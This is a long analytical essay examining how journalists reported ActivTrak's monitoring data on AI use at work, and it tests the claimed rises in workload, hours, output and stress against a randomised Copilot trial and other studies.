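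The percentages are the same whichever sample a journalist names, but readers who believe the figures cover everybody have no reason to ask how ActivTrak picked the 6% of the sample behind them. Those 10,584 people are plenty for estimating an average, but they may not be typical. They could, for instance, include an unusual number who had just changed jobs or taken on a big project. Landymore also repeated the Journal's description of the analysis as one of the biggest studies so far of AI's effects on work habits, which suits the full dataset better than the before-and-after comparison.

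### Two different falls of 9%

ActivTrak's report contains two different 9% declines. AI users' daily focus time fell by 23 minutes, while non-users' hardly changed. The average focused session among all employees, whether or not they used AI, became 76 seconds shorter between 2023 and 2025.

Burleigh used the figure for all employees and presented it as an effect of AI. She put it in her headline, next to the doubling of email time, and wrote that employees "have had to actually sacrifice deep-thinking time" to fit in the extra routine work. She mentioned a three-year decline in focus, which suggests that the figure describes a trend. The session length of a whole workforce could have fallen for reasons other than AI, such as new meeting habits or a return to noisy offices.

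The figure for AI users would have supported her argument better because it can be compared with the figure for non-users. If new meeting habits had been reducing everyone's focus time, non-users should have lost some too. Landymore correctly reported that focused work fell by 9% for AI users and stayed the same for "AI abstainers". This doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since people who take up AI may differ from those who don't. If the 9% loss was 23 minutes a day, AI users went from about four and a quarter hours of daily focus time to a little under four.

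Small and ForkLog also reported a 9% fall in focused work, but did not say that it applied only to AI users. Both had described the study as covering 164,000 workers, so a reader would naturally assume the 9% applied to all of them. ActivTrak found that daily focus time fell by only 2%, or four minutes, among all employees.

### The missing good news

None of the four articles in the table mentions that the average workday became nine minutes shorter, that burnout risk fell by 22%, or that AI users had 9% more days of healthy utilisation than non-users. ActivTrak listed the last of these findings directly above the fall in AI users' focus time, so a journalist who copied the focus time figure would almost certainly have seen it.

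It is reasonable to leave the shorter workday out of an article about AI, because the trend covers all employees and so does not show how AI affected anyone's hours. By that standard, Burleigh should also have left out the session length. She reported one discouraging trend from the figures for all employees and omitted two encouraging ones.

ForkLog's omission is harder to defend, because ForkLog made a claim about working hours. It wrote that the statistics "refute the theory of reduced working hours" because AI users worked eight minutes longer than their colleagues. The 2026 report does not contain this figure, which may have come from the 2025 edition, perhaps through another article. An eight-minute gap between the two groups would not refute the theory anyway, because AI users may have worked longer days before they started using AI.

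Williams reported the shorter workday near the top of the article. Williams also chose careful wording, writing that AI adoption "has coincided with" denser workdays, which describes the timing without claiming a cause.

The coverage left out the fall in burnout risk and added warnings about burnout. Ranganathan, who led the Berkeley study, told the Journal, according to Landymore, that using AI to do more and more could lead over time to "cognitive overload, burnout, poorer decision-making and declining work quality". Small repeated much of this wording but wrote that "the findings suggest" AI could lead to "cognitive overload, burnout, and declining work quality over time". Because the only findings in his article are ActivTrak's, his readers would conclude that the company's data had pointed to burnout, when it had reported lower burnout risk.

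Burleigh attributed her warnings more carefully. She cited the Berkeley study for the risk of burnout and the Boston Consulting Group for "AI brain fry", mental fatigue from overseeing AI tools. But she opened by saying that AI is "increasing strain for most employees", and in the next sentence cited the report from ActivTrak, which did not measure strain. A photograph of a stressed worker at a laptop ran above the text.

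Readers who see burnout discussed alongside ActivTrak's data would want to know that the company's own measure of burnout risk had gone down. The missing figure would not have proved these warnings wrong, because the measure counts long hours, and someone can be exhausted after a short day of constant switching between tasks.

### The same problem in the autumn

ActivTrak gave journalists a simpler number in late October, when it announced that AI users had workdays "up to 90 minutes longer" than non-users. The full range was 48 to 90 minutes.

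PCWPlus gave each group's average hours and explained that 90 minutes was the most extreme case. But it wrote in its summary line that AI lengthens workdays, which a comparison of different people cannot show. Wilkins's headline for Futurism has a similar problem, because saying that employees "end up" working more suggests that their hours grew after they started using AI.

A day later a Ukrainian site retold his article and reported the maximum as the average. According to InternetUA's *ШІ не звільняє від роботи, а додає її* (2026) ("AI does not free people from work, it adds to it"), office workers who use AI work 90 minutes longer a day on average. The article gives the groups' average hours correctly further down, so an attentive reader could have spotted the mistake. InternetUA also attributed the longer days to time spent checking and correcting what AI produces, but ActivTrak's software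 could not distinguish correcting an AI draft from writing a new one.

### "Productivity trap"

The phrase "productivity trap" does not appear in ActivTrak's report or press release, or in the articles by Small, Burleigh, Landymore and ForkLog. Landymore used a similar phrase, "vicious cycle", for the Berkeley finding that AI raised expectations of how fast people should work, which made them rely on AI even more to keep up.

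The phrase "productivity trap" appears on smaller sites. The marketing blog post *Your AI Tools Are Creating Work, Not Saving It* traces it to "The AI Productivity Trap", metaintro's summary of a ResumeTemplates.com survey. In that survey, 31% of American workers said their workload grew after their company rolled out AI, and some of them said their employer now expected two to four times as much work. The blogger called AI a "workload multiplier" for about one worker in three and argued that ActivTrak's independent data made the result hard to dismiss.

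The survey and ActivTrak's data do not match as closely as that suggests. The survey asked people about their workload, which ActivTrak's software cannot measure, and more than two-thirds of the workers did not report an increase. ActivTrak found that people spent more time in every category, but that is an average across its users, so it does not show how many of them had more to do.

Another post, *The Dark Side of AI Productivity*, defines the phrase as "speed without relief" and describes a trap in which tasks that used to take hours now take minutes, managers notice, and they assign more work. Neither post is evidence that this happens, but both show what people mean by the phrase.

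OMR's *Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) uses a related expression, "high-speed trap", for the results of the Berkeley study, where the extra work has a different origin. According to Counts, writing for Berkeley's Haas School of Business, AI expanded what employees felt able and willing to do, and they often took on more without being asked. An employer who assigns too much can assign less, but if people give themselves extra work because AI makes each new task look easy, a promise from management to keep their targets unchanged may not help much.

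Schawbel wrote in a Fortune commentary in August 2026 that workers "are not getting time back" but are getting more work "on a faster clock". He cited ActivTrak and a survey by the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, which covered 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries. The survey found that employees saved more than two hours a day by using AI, and that 60% felt pressure to use it to boost their productivity.

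Schawbel called the research consistent, but it disagrees on one point. The survey figures he cited had AI saving workers two hours a day, while ActivTrak found no evidence that it was freeing capacity. Both results could be right if other work immediately filled the two hours. However, the survey figures do not show where the time went, and people may overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

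In a productivity trap, the employer gets more output, but the worker who produces it gets no free time in return. Some commentary on ActivTrak's findings described a different problem. Newport worries that people end up busier without producing more high-value work, and InternetUA wrote that the expected leap in productivity had mostly failed to arrive. In both accounts, AI disappoints workers and employers alike.

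### The trap argument

No single article sets out the whole argument, but the coverage as a whole contains all its parts. The argument needs one premise that workload rose and another that AI caused the rise, because someone who starts using AI may then get more work for an unrelated reason, such as a colleague leaving. It also needs separate premises about output and stress, since people can get more done without feeling worse.

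The premise about saved time is what makes this a trap. If the premise is false because people take the saved time off, the conclusion is false too. But the premise could also be false because AI saves no time. Workers would then still have no free time, but because the tool does not work as advertised, which calls for a different remedy. Most of the executives' forecasts are not due for years, so the conclusion can only be about the promise as it stands today.

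1. Workload rises after people adopt AI. ActivTrak infers this from the extra time that people spent in each category of application.
2. AI causes the rise. Landymore assumes as much when he writes that AI is forcing employees to work harder.
3. Output rises. ActivTrak describes longer productive time within a shorter workday as "more output in less time".
4. Stress rises. Journalists took this from the Berkeley and Boston Consulting Group studies, because ActivTrak does not measure how people feel.
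5. The time that AI saves goes into more work. This is the explanation that Mauch gave to the Journal.

Therefore, the promise that AI would give workers free time has failed.

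## Did AI raise the workload?

The trap argument starts from two premises, that workload rises after people adopt AI and that AI causes the rise. Most of the coverage based both premises on the extra time that 10,584 people spent in email, chat and other applications after they began using AI. Time spent in applications is not a direct measure of workload, and ActivTrak's figures are hard to reconcile with one another.

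### Hours, application time, density and workload

Suppose an analyst writes five reports in a 40-hour week. With AI, she writes the same five in 35 hours. Her workload is the same, but her work density has risen because she gets more done in each hour. If her manager then asks for a sixth report, she needs 42 hours. Each report still takes an hour less than it did before AI, but her workload is up by a fifth and her week is two hours longer.

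Time in an application can change independently of all three. A salesman who used to phone his clients and now writes to them spends more time in email, even if he has no more clients. A support worker who answers 60 messages a day instead of 40 may still spend eight hours in the chat window. Her workload would be half again as large, but ActivTrak's time measures would hardly change. Application time can therefore overstate a change in workload or miss it.

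In October 2026 Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 79% used AI for work, and 46% of those users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it. That is about 36% of everyone polled, not far from the 31% in the earlier ResumeTemplates.com survey.

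These answers are better evidence for the first premise than anything in ActivTrak's data, because they concern workload itself. They also suggest that a rise is common but not typical, since more than half of AI users did not report one. There is no figure for non-users to compare with the 46%, and non-users might have given the same answer if employers were asking more of everyone that year.

### Checking the category increases

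The smallest increase ActivTrak reported in any work category was 27%. If the measured categories made up all productive time, an increase of that size would have taken someone from the 2023 average of 6 hours 17 minutes a day to about eight hours. The average for all employees reached only 6 hours 36 minutes in 2025.

The gap is less damning than it looks because the two figures describe different people. The share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80% between 2023 and 2025, so about 27% of the workforce took it up in that time. If each of those people had gained 102 minutes and nobody else had changed, the overall average would have risen by about 28 minutes, compared with the actual rise of 19.

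In the mid-year update, Altemus reports that AI users have 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day, 17 minutes more than non-users. If taking up AI had added 27%, these users would have started at about 5 hours 10 minutes, more than an hour below the non-users. Even allowing for the update's later period and different sample, that is hard to believe, because ActivTrak describes the people who adopt AI as high performers.

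Workers also could have found only about 20 of the extra 102 minutes a day by cutting other screen use, because productive time was already about 95% of screen time. The rest would have had to come from breaks, work away from the screen, or a longer day. It is much more likely that the measured categories covered only part of the day.

The collaboration figures are even odder. Chat rose by 145%, but collaboration, which includes chat, rose by only 5%. If no other part of collaboration fell, chat made up at most 3.4% of it (5% ÷ 145%) before these people adopted AI.

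The average employee spent about 39 minutes a day on collaboration in 2023. On that basis, chat would have taken at most 80 seconds a day, growing to a little over three minutes. One of the report's most quoted increases would then amount to about two minutes a day. These figures would also mean that hardly anyone used chat, which is strange for companies that work largely on computers.

Even this does not reconcile the 5% figure with the claimed 27% minimum. If chat and meetings both rose by at least 27%, their total must have too. Either ActivTrak did not count meeting software among the measured categories, or it calculated the 5% in some other way.

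People spent only three to four minutes a day in the AI tools themselves. That is little use to account for a doubling of email, and ActivTrak does not describe how AI would have caused it. A short exchange with a chatbot can still create a lot of work, for instance if it produces a long document that several colleagues then have to read. Some use of AI built into email programs may also be counted in the email figure.

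Several things could reconcile the numbers:

- **Different people.** The 10,584 users may have had unusual jobs, or unusually little recorded activity at the start.
- **Small categories.** An activity that grew from one minute a day to four and a half would show an increase of about 350%, close to the top of ActivTrak's range.
- **Switching.** ActivTrak separates collaboration from multitasking. If people dipped in and out of chat more often, some of the extra chat time may have counted as multitasking.
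- **Averages of percentages.** If one person's email time goes from 5 minutes to 20 and another's from 60 to 40, their average change is +133%, although together they spend less time on email than before.
- **Totals instead of daily averages.** An employee who had been on the system for only 90 days before trying AI would show twice as much of everything in the following 180, even if every working day were identical.

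The last possibility would explain why no category fell, which is odd because people's days have a fixed number of hours. It is only a guess, and ActivTrak has published too little about its method to show which explanation is right.

The weekend figures have a similar gap. Average Saturday hours per worker can rise because the people who worked least on Saturdays have stopped working that day, so the increase alone doesn't support ActivTrak's denial that it was "a story about a small group of workaholics".

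The average time worked by people who work on Saturdays can rise even as total Saturday work falls. If five people work for one hour and five for 5 hours 20 minutes, the average is 3 hours 10 minutes. If four of the one-hour people then stop working on Saturdays, the average for the remaining six is 4 hours 37 minutes, which matches the rise ActivTrak reported, but total Saturday work has fallen by four hours.

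This may not have happened. A year earlier, ActivTrak reported that the small share of employees who work at weekends had grown by 9% since 2023. But without a share for 2025, the longer average does not show whether employees as a whole worked more at weekends.

### Why the before-and-after comparison does not establish a cause

Suppose email time really did double. The second premise requires that it would not have doubled without AI.

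Comparing people with their own past rules out fixed differences in character as the reason their email increased. If AI users are more ambitious than other employees, they were probably more ambitious six months earlier too. But the comparison doesn't rule out the effects of other changes during the same year. Someone promoted in March may get more email by April because she now manages a team, and may try ChatGPT for the first time because she has more to write. The promotion would then have caused the increase in both her email and her AI use.

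If the adopters are high performers who use AI to "take on more work", as Altemus describes them, their responsibilities are more likely to have been growing already, because managers tend to give such people bigger jobs. In the comparison, that growth would look like an effect of AI.

Busy periods could distort the result in either direction. An accountant who starts using AI as tax season begins will look busier afterwards, while one who starts at the peak may look less busy in the following months, as though AI had reduced the workload.

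The usual way to isolate AI's effect is to measure the change over the same dates among similar workers who did not adopt AI, and subtract it from the adopters' change. If adopters' email rose by 104% and their colleagues' by 90%, only the remaining 14 percentage points could be due to AI. This assumes that email would have risen equally in both groups without AI. ActivTrak reported no comparison group for any of the category increases.

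ActivTrak's trend figures allow a rough comparison for collaboration. Among all employees, collaboration time rose by 34% between 2023 and 2025. At a steady rate, that is between 7% and 8% every six months, which is the time between the midpoints of the 180 days before adoption and the 180 days after. The adopters' collaboration time rose by 5%. The trend may not have been steady, and the samples differ, but on these numbers people who took up AI increased their collaboration no faster than the workforce around them. ActivTrak gives no such trend for email or chat.

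A defender of the second premise can point to focus time, which ActivTrak found fell by 23 minutes a day among AI users but not among non-users. This is a better comparison than the one for email, because a cause that affected everyone should have reduced non-users' focus time too.

The focus-time result is also roughly consistent with the change in the overall average, unlike the category increases. If about 27% of the workforce took up AI between 2023 and 2025 and each new user lost 23 minutes of focus time, the overall average would have fallen by about six minutes, which is close to the recorded fall of four.

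But the promoted employee would show the same result, since new managers lose quiet hours whether or not they use AI. The non-users are also an odd comparison group. By 2025 they were only a fifth of employees, and some may have had jobs with little use for AI and little reason to change. The result makes it more plausible that AI changes how people divide their day, but it gives little support to the claim about workload, because focus time can fall while the amount of work stays the same.

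### A randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot

Deciding by lottery who gets AI is the surest way to separate its effects from those of promotions and busy seasons. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues did this with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Between September 2023 and October 2024, half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents, while the other half carried on as before. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and the fourth is at Harvard.

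The researchers used activity data from the programs, covering at least four months before the first licences and up to 24 weeks after. Before the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the main measures. Using Copilot was optional. About 90% of those with a licence tried it, and the average licence holder used it in 41% of weeks, although firms' averages ranged from 6% to 75%.

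Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours, or 11%, counting people who received a licence but didn't use it. Dillon and colleagues estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks.

The researchers derived the larger figure from the lottery rather than by comparing regular users with everyone else, because people chose whether to become regular users. Their estimates imply that a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users. If email time did not change for the others, the whole average reduction of 1.3 hours came from that 36%, who each saved about 3.6 hours. This estimate is somewhat too high if occasional users saved time too.

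Regular Copilot users spent less time on email but still replied to about as many conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, and took no longer to answer. Their email time outside normal working hours also fell by about 50 minutes a week.

Part of the saving may come from how Microsoft's data record email. Timing starts when someone opens a message, and regular users opened about 21 fewer messages a week, probably because Copilot summarised some of them. The data may not include the time spent reading those summaries.

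People used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, than anywhere else, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon on the same trial, offers a possible reason. If AI makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them, which would cancel out any time saved.

The results for documents are less precise, because fewer than half of the workers used Word regularly. Regular Copilot users finished co-written documents about 25% sooner, cutting roughly three days from an average of twelve. Documents with a single author took as long as before. According to the companion report, workers with access created modestly more documents, but in the full paper the increase in completed documents is small and not statistically significant. Dillon and colleagues concluded that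 workers had not taken on new responsibilities.

| Activity | ActivTrak, after people adopted AI | Copilot trial, effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Email time | +104% | −31% |
| Meetings | Collaboration +5%, including chat | No significant change |
| Documents | Not given | No significant change in time or number; shared ones finished 25% sooner |
| Uninterrupted time | Focus time −23 minutes a day | About four more hours a week in long blocks without email |

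The last row compares different measures. The trial counted any email-free block of at least 30 minutes in the working day, so a two-hour meeting without email would add to its figure but not to ActivTrak's focus time.

The email results are easier to compare. Time spent on email fell in the trial but rose in ActivTrak's data. The trial also shows how much the missing minutes matter. If ActivTrak's users had started at the trial's figure of 11.7 hours of email a week, a 104% increase would have taken them to nearly 24 hours, or almost five hours every working day. They must have started much lower, or ActivTrak must count email time much more narrowly.

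Both results could be accurate. ActivTrak's users mostly worked with ChatGPT, which is separate from their email, while Copilot was designed to help people get through their inboxes. The firms in the trial had also volunteered to be early adopters. But if AI use increased email, the effect would likely show up with a tool built into an email program, and the lottery makes the trial much stronger evidence about cause. The trial counts heavily against the idea that AI use alone doubles the time people spend on email.

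The trial is weaker evidence about workload as a whole. The researchers could see only activity in Microsoft's programs, so they did not know how long people worked in total or whether they spent the saved hours on other tasks. Also, about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had a licence for the tool, and a manager has little reason to raise a team's targets when one or two members have it. If workloads rise because employers adjust their expectations once everyone has AI, this trial would not have shown it.

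Dillon and colleagues looked for an early sign by splitting the workers into two halves by how many of their close colleagues also had Copilot. Time spent on email fell by about the same amount in both halves. But even in the half with more such colleagues, only 37% of colleagues had the tool on average, well short of a whole team.

### AI and total hours

Studies of total working hours cover some of what the Copilot trial could not. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that Americans in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Their main sample of 124,385 people, interviewed between 2004 and 2023, excludes the technology industry so that the results describe workers who use AI rather than those who build it.

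The survey has no questions about AI, so the researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by using language models to compare descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. They compared occupations a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking with those three-quarters of the way up. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, working time in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 hours a week relative to the less exposed ones. Over the whole period from 2004, with a broader measure of AI, people in the more exposed occupations worked 2.25 hours a week longer. About half of that difference remained when the researchers looked only at changes within the same occupation.

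Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons why AI might lengthen the working week. When AI makes an hour of work more valuable, an extra hour pays more. AI also helps employers monitor their staff, and during the shift to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring. Finally, where workers have little bargaining power, they cannot turn higher productivity into time off. The researchers found the largest increases in hours in such labour markets, and in industries where competition passes the gains on to customers.

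The point about monitoring is relevant to ActivTrak because all its customers track their staff. Monitoring could help explain long hours among everyone in the company's data, but it couldn't explain a difference between AI users and colleagues who are monitored just as much.

The study supports the trap argument more directly than ActivTrak's application times do, because it measures whole days and includes people who do not work at a monitored computer. However, it measures how exposed occupations are to AI, not how much people use it. The researchers also treat the arrival of ChatGPT as a natural experiment, which is valid only if nothing else changed the hours of exposed occupations at the same time. Each person described only one day, so the researchers could not track changes in any individual's hours.

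The size of the effect is another reason for caution. According to Dillon and colleagues, 41% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. If use was similar in the United States and only users worked longer, each would have had to add about nine hours a week, more than a working day, to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Most people were still trying the tool out at the time. Either employers also lengthened non-users' hours, or something other than AI accounts for part of the rise.

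Other studies of hours have not found the same increase. Dillon and colleagues cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that the spread of AI chatbots in Denmark had no measurable effect on hours or earnings. In the United States, Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined official labour statistics with measures of AI exposure and adoption. They found that AI increased hours, but that this effect weakened markedly after the introduction of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that hours jumped at that point.

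Ahn and Carollo also found that workers with high AI exposure and adoption had become noticeably more likely to change their activities within the same job. That fits the case of the promoted employee, whose duties and AI use change together, but AI could also have caused the change in duties.

### ActivTrak's later comparisons

ActivTrak has returned to the question several times, mostly by comparing AI users with non-users instead of following people from before they adopted AI.

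| Published | People | Difference between AI users and non-users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 218,900 at 777 companies | Workday 8 minutes longer |
| July 2026 | 120,620 at 1,009 companies | Productive time 17 minutes longer |
| October 2026 | 9,140 at 467 companies | Workday 48 to 90 minutes longer |

The table does not show that the gap widened as people used AI more, because the July figure is for productive time and the others are for the length of the workday. ActivTrak also seems to have changed its measures between reports. In its March 2026 report, the average focused session lasted 13 minutes. Patel (2026), in Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier, Now Study Finds...*, gives the October figures as 37.8 minutes for heavy AI users and 48.2 for light ones, which is too large a difference to be a real change in attention spans within a year.

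The company has also drawn conflicting conclusions. In July, Altemus described the fear that deep AI use leads to overwork and wrote that the data suggested "the exact opposite". Her evidence was that the deepest users had a shorter average workday than the tier below them. But she did not give the average for non-users, so her figures do not show whether either tier worked longer or shorter days than people without AI.

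In August, ActivTrak's chief executive, Farris (2026), used the same data in *What 120,620 workers reveal about AI maturity* to warn against pushing everyone towards the deepest use. The share of healthy utilisation was 75% in the middle tier and about 5 percentage points lower in the deepest tier, about the same as among people who barely used AI. Farris wrote that the Lab had documented "how AI actually changed the way people work", but her figures only compare people in different tiers.

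By late October, ActivTrak was saying that AI users worked longer. Mauch said that AI may speed up individual tasks but "contributes to longer workdays", and Wilkins suggested that employers might be using AI as an excuse to demand more work. Patel was more careful, noting that people who already work long days may simply be more likely to adopt AI.

Differences in the jobs people do could produce a gap of this size even if AI had no effect. Suppose managers work nine hours a day and clerks seven and a half, with or without AI. If 80% of AI users are managers but only 10% of non-users are, users average 8 hours 42 minutes a day and non-users 7 hours 39 minutes, a difference of 63 minutes.

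ActivTrak's definition of a heavy user adds to the problem. Heavy users spend more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, regular users between 10 and 45 minutes, and light users less than 10. Someone who uses AI for six minutes of every hour exceeds 45 minutes in a nine-hour day but not in a six-hour one. Working longer can therefore help make someone a heavy user, even if AI has no effect on how long they work.

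It is also unclear whether the heaviest users had the longest days. Wilkins gave 8.4 to 9.1 hours as the range for heavy users, but Patel gave it for AI users in general. Patel also reported that heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, and that this work made up 32.3% of their workday, compared with 31.9% for non-users. If both percentages refer to the full workday, the 18-minute difference fits a heavy user's day of 8.4 hours, which would produce a difference of about 17 minutes, much better than a day of 9.1 hours, which would produce about 31.

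On that reading, the people whose days were 90 minutes longer were those who used AI less. This would count against the view that AI lengthens the day, since heavier users should then work longer hours. It would also bring the October results closer to those Altemus published in July, in which the deepest users had shorter days than the tier below.

The steadiness of the July gap is also ambiguous. Altemus took it as proof of a lasting gain in efficiency, but a lasting difference between the kinds of people who use AI and those who don't would produce the same pattern.

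ActivTrak already has the data for a better test. It followed the same 120,620 people for three quarters, and the deepest tier grew from 1,739 to 2,369 users between the first and second quarters of 2026. ActivTrak could compare the hours of people who moved up, before and after the move, with those of colleagues in similar jobs who stayed in their tier. So far it has published only the averages for each group.

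## Did output and stress rise?

The trap argument also assumes that people produce more and feel more stressed once they have AI. ActivTrak measured neither output nor stress, and based its statements about both on hours. Better evidence from other researchers suggests that AI makes people faster at certain tasks and tires a minority who have to supervise it closely.

### Productive time and output

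ActivTrak claimed "more output in less time" because productive time rose while the workday got shorter. Productive time is time spent in approved applications, so the increase doesn't show whether people finished more work.

Suppose two insurance clerks each log 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time, the average for 2025, but one settles 20 claims and the other 12. If the faster clerk gets an AI tool, settles her 20 claims in five hours and spends the rest of the day reading the news, her productive time falls by more than an hour and a half, although her output is unchanged. If the tool makes mistakes that she has to stay late to correct, her productive time rises for the same 20 claims.

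Economists define labour productivity as output divided by hours worked, and productive time is part of the hours. If employees finished exactly as much in 2025 as in 2023, the extra 19 minutes a day would mean they had become almost 5% less productive per hour in those applications. ActivTrak's figures are equally compatible with a large gain in productivity.

ActivTrak has treated hours as output on other occasions. Its July press release, *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026), treats AI users' 17 extra minutes of productive time as evidence of a link between AI and "overall productive output". A year earlier, according to Sibayan's *New Research Indicates Large-Scale Employee Underperformance* (2025), ActivTrak announced that businesses were getting only 87% of the output they expected from their staff. The company calculated a loss equivalent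 to 130 workers in every 1,000, based on an average of 6 hours 50 minutes of productive time a day. This method would count someone who finished a full day's work in six hours as adding to the loss.

ActivTrak's AI Insights add-on includes a measure that is somewhat closer to results, "core activity efficiency", which ActivTrak defines as the share of productive time that people spend in applications their employer considers critical. It might show that a sales team was spending more time in its customer database, but not whether the team was selling more.

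### The 7 to 10% sweet spot

ActivTrak's main evidence that AI improves productivity is its "sweet spot", the users who spent 7% to 10% of their hours in AI tools. Altemus calls them "the most productive AI users", but their score of 95% is only average if ActivTrak measured it as productive time divided by total time. The score and the average are both rounded, so they could differ by up to one percentage point, or about four minutes in a day with just under seven hours of screen time.

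ActivTrak may instead have meant utilisation, but that would hardly change the result. An employee who works the average 6 hours 36 minutes against a seven-hour goal has a utilisation of 94%, and three more minutes would bring it to 95%.

Even a clear lead would not show that AI caused it. The sweet spot contains only 3% of AI users, or just under 4,000 people, and they may have unusual jobs. A programmer who works all day in a code editor and a chatbot could score highly because her employer approves of both programs.

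Time in AI tools can also raise the score directly. According to the AI Insights glossary, ActivTrak counts time in an AI tool as productive if the employer has labeled the tool productive. If the March report followed the same rule, up to a tenth of the productive time of people in the sweet spot could come from chatbot use alone.

An employee who spends a tenth of her day in a chatbot, and whose other screen time is 95% productive, scores 95.5% if her employer labels the chatbot productive and 85.5% if the label is unproductive. Anyone who spent at least 7% of the day in tools not labeled productive could not score above 93%, so a tier's average depends partly on how many employers had labeled the tools productive.

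By the summer ActivTrak had reported a second sweet spot, this time for "healthy balance", among people who used AI for routine tasks. It is based on healthy utilisation, which, like the first measure, does not track output.

The two sweet spots also contain different people. Under the glossary's definitions, someone who asks a chatbot one question every working day is in the second sweet spot. Someone who spends 8% of her productive time in AI tools but doesn't use them on Fridays is in the tier below, with people who barely use AI. An employer who followed the March advice could therefore move staff out of the group that ActivTrak recommended in July.

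### Studies that come closer to output

The Microsoft Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues is more informative because the researchers counted some of what people finished. Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, in 31% less time, and did not complete significantly more documents. In email, AI saved time without raising output, which is a productivity gain, but the trap argument depends on output rising.

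The regular users saved 3.6 hours a week on email, or about 43 minutes a working day. ActivTrak would probably have recorded this as a drop in productive time, unless they spent the saved time in another approved application.

Evidence for whole economies is mixed. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), a March article on AI and mental fatigue, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but did find gains in customer service and software development. The article also cites a survey of 6,000 senior executives, 90% of whom saw no sign that AI had affected productivity or employment at their companies over the previous three years, roughly the period ActivTrak's data cover. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

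The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis was more positive. In February 2025 it estimated that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used generative AI, and that this raised overall productivity by 1.1%. The overall gain was much smaller because people used AI for only a small part of their working hours, about 3% if both estimates are right.

In ActivTrak's sample, people spent 0.8% of their work hours in AI tools in 2025. If they were 33% more productive during those hours, their output would rise by about a quarter of 1%, or roughly one extra minute of work a day. The true gain could be larger, because someone may ask a chatbot for an outline in one minute and write from it for an hour. But the effect would have to be much larger for AI to explain a noticeable rise in these companies' output.

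To support a more optimistic view, ActivTrak quotes the accounting firm PwC, which found in 2025 that revenue per employee had grown three times as fast in the industries most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Revenue is a closer measure of output than hours worked. But revenue per employee also rises when companies raise prices or replace staff with contractors, and a comparison of industries can't separate these causes from AI.

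Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, based on a May 2026 poll of Americans, reports that 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency. Among people who used it for one or two purposes, 45% reported a benefit, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Using AI for more purposes may make people more productive, but people who find it helpful are also likely to look for more uses for it.

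Of the people who used AI for coding or automation, 77% said it had a positive effect, compared with 65% of those who used it for search or research. Gallup concluded that the benefits seem to be concentrated in individual tasks, and that wider changes in how organisations work are less common.

Time saved on a task can easily disappear within an organisation. If a lawyer uses AI to draft a contract in one hour instead of three, and the contract then waits a week for a director's signature, the client receives it only two hours sooner. To serve clients faster, the company would have to change the approval process. Farris, ActivTrak's chief executive, similarly argues that a company has only produced "more AI slop, faster" if employees speed up their own tasks while the process around them stays the same.

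Gallup's figures are also opinions about productivity, which may differ from the amount people finish. The results depend on who answers, since 21% of leaders called AI's effect extremely positive, compared with 13% of employees without management duties.

AI therefore plausibly raises output in some jobs, such as customer service and programming. There is no evidence on whether output rose or not for the 10,584 people whose email and chat time was reported in the news.

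### What burnout risk and disengagement risk can show

ActivTrak's own figures on stress are evidence against the trap argument, since burnout risk and overutilisation both fell between 2023 and 2025. Burnout risk rose in only five industries, with the highest figures in logistics (9%) and in cloud and legal services (8% each).

These figures show that fewer people had very long days at the computer for most of the year. They are less informative about stress. An employee counts as at risk only if she is overutilised for more than three-quarters of the year, so a tax accountant who works ten-hour days for four months and normal days otherwise is not counted. Neither is a call-centre worker who now handles twice as many complaints in the same seven hours.

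The improvement also can't be credited to AI, because the trend includes people who never used it. Employers' goals could explain some of the change, since the same working day can fall into a different category under ActivTrak's older default goal of six productive hours than under the newer one of seven:

| Productive time a day | With a six-hour goal | With a seven-hour goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5h 15m | Healthy | Underutilised |
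| 6h 30m | Healthy | Healthy |
| 7h 30m | Overutilised | Healthy |
| 8h 30m | Overutilised | Overutilised |

If more of the companies had seven-hour goals in 2025 than in 2023, burnout risk would have fallen and disengagement risk would have risen even if nobody's hours had changed. Both moved that way, and most of the rise in disengagement risk came between 2024 and 2025. But higher goals should also have increased the share of underutilised employees, which fell from 22% to 18%. ActivTrak does not report the goals used to calculate its figures, so this explanation is a guess.

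The fall in underutilisation is hard to reconcile with the rise in disengagement risk. In 2025, 23% of employees were at risk, meaning they were underutilised for more than 75% of the year. If the 18% underutilisation figure is an average over the year, these employees alone account for at least 17 percentage points of it (23% × 75%). Everyone else could have been underutilised for only about 1% of the time, or two or three working days a year. That is implausible, so ActivTrak probably calculated the two figures in different ways.

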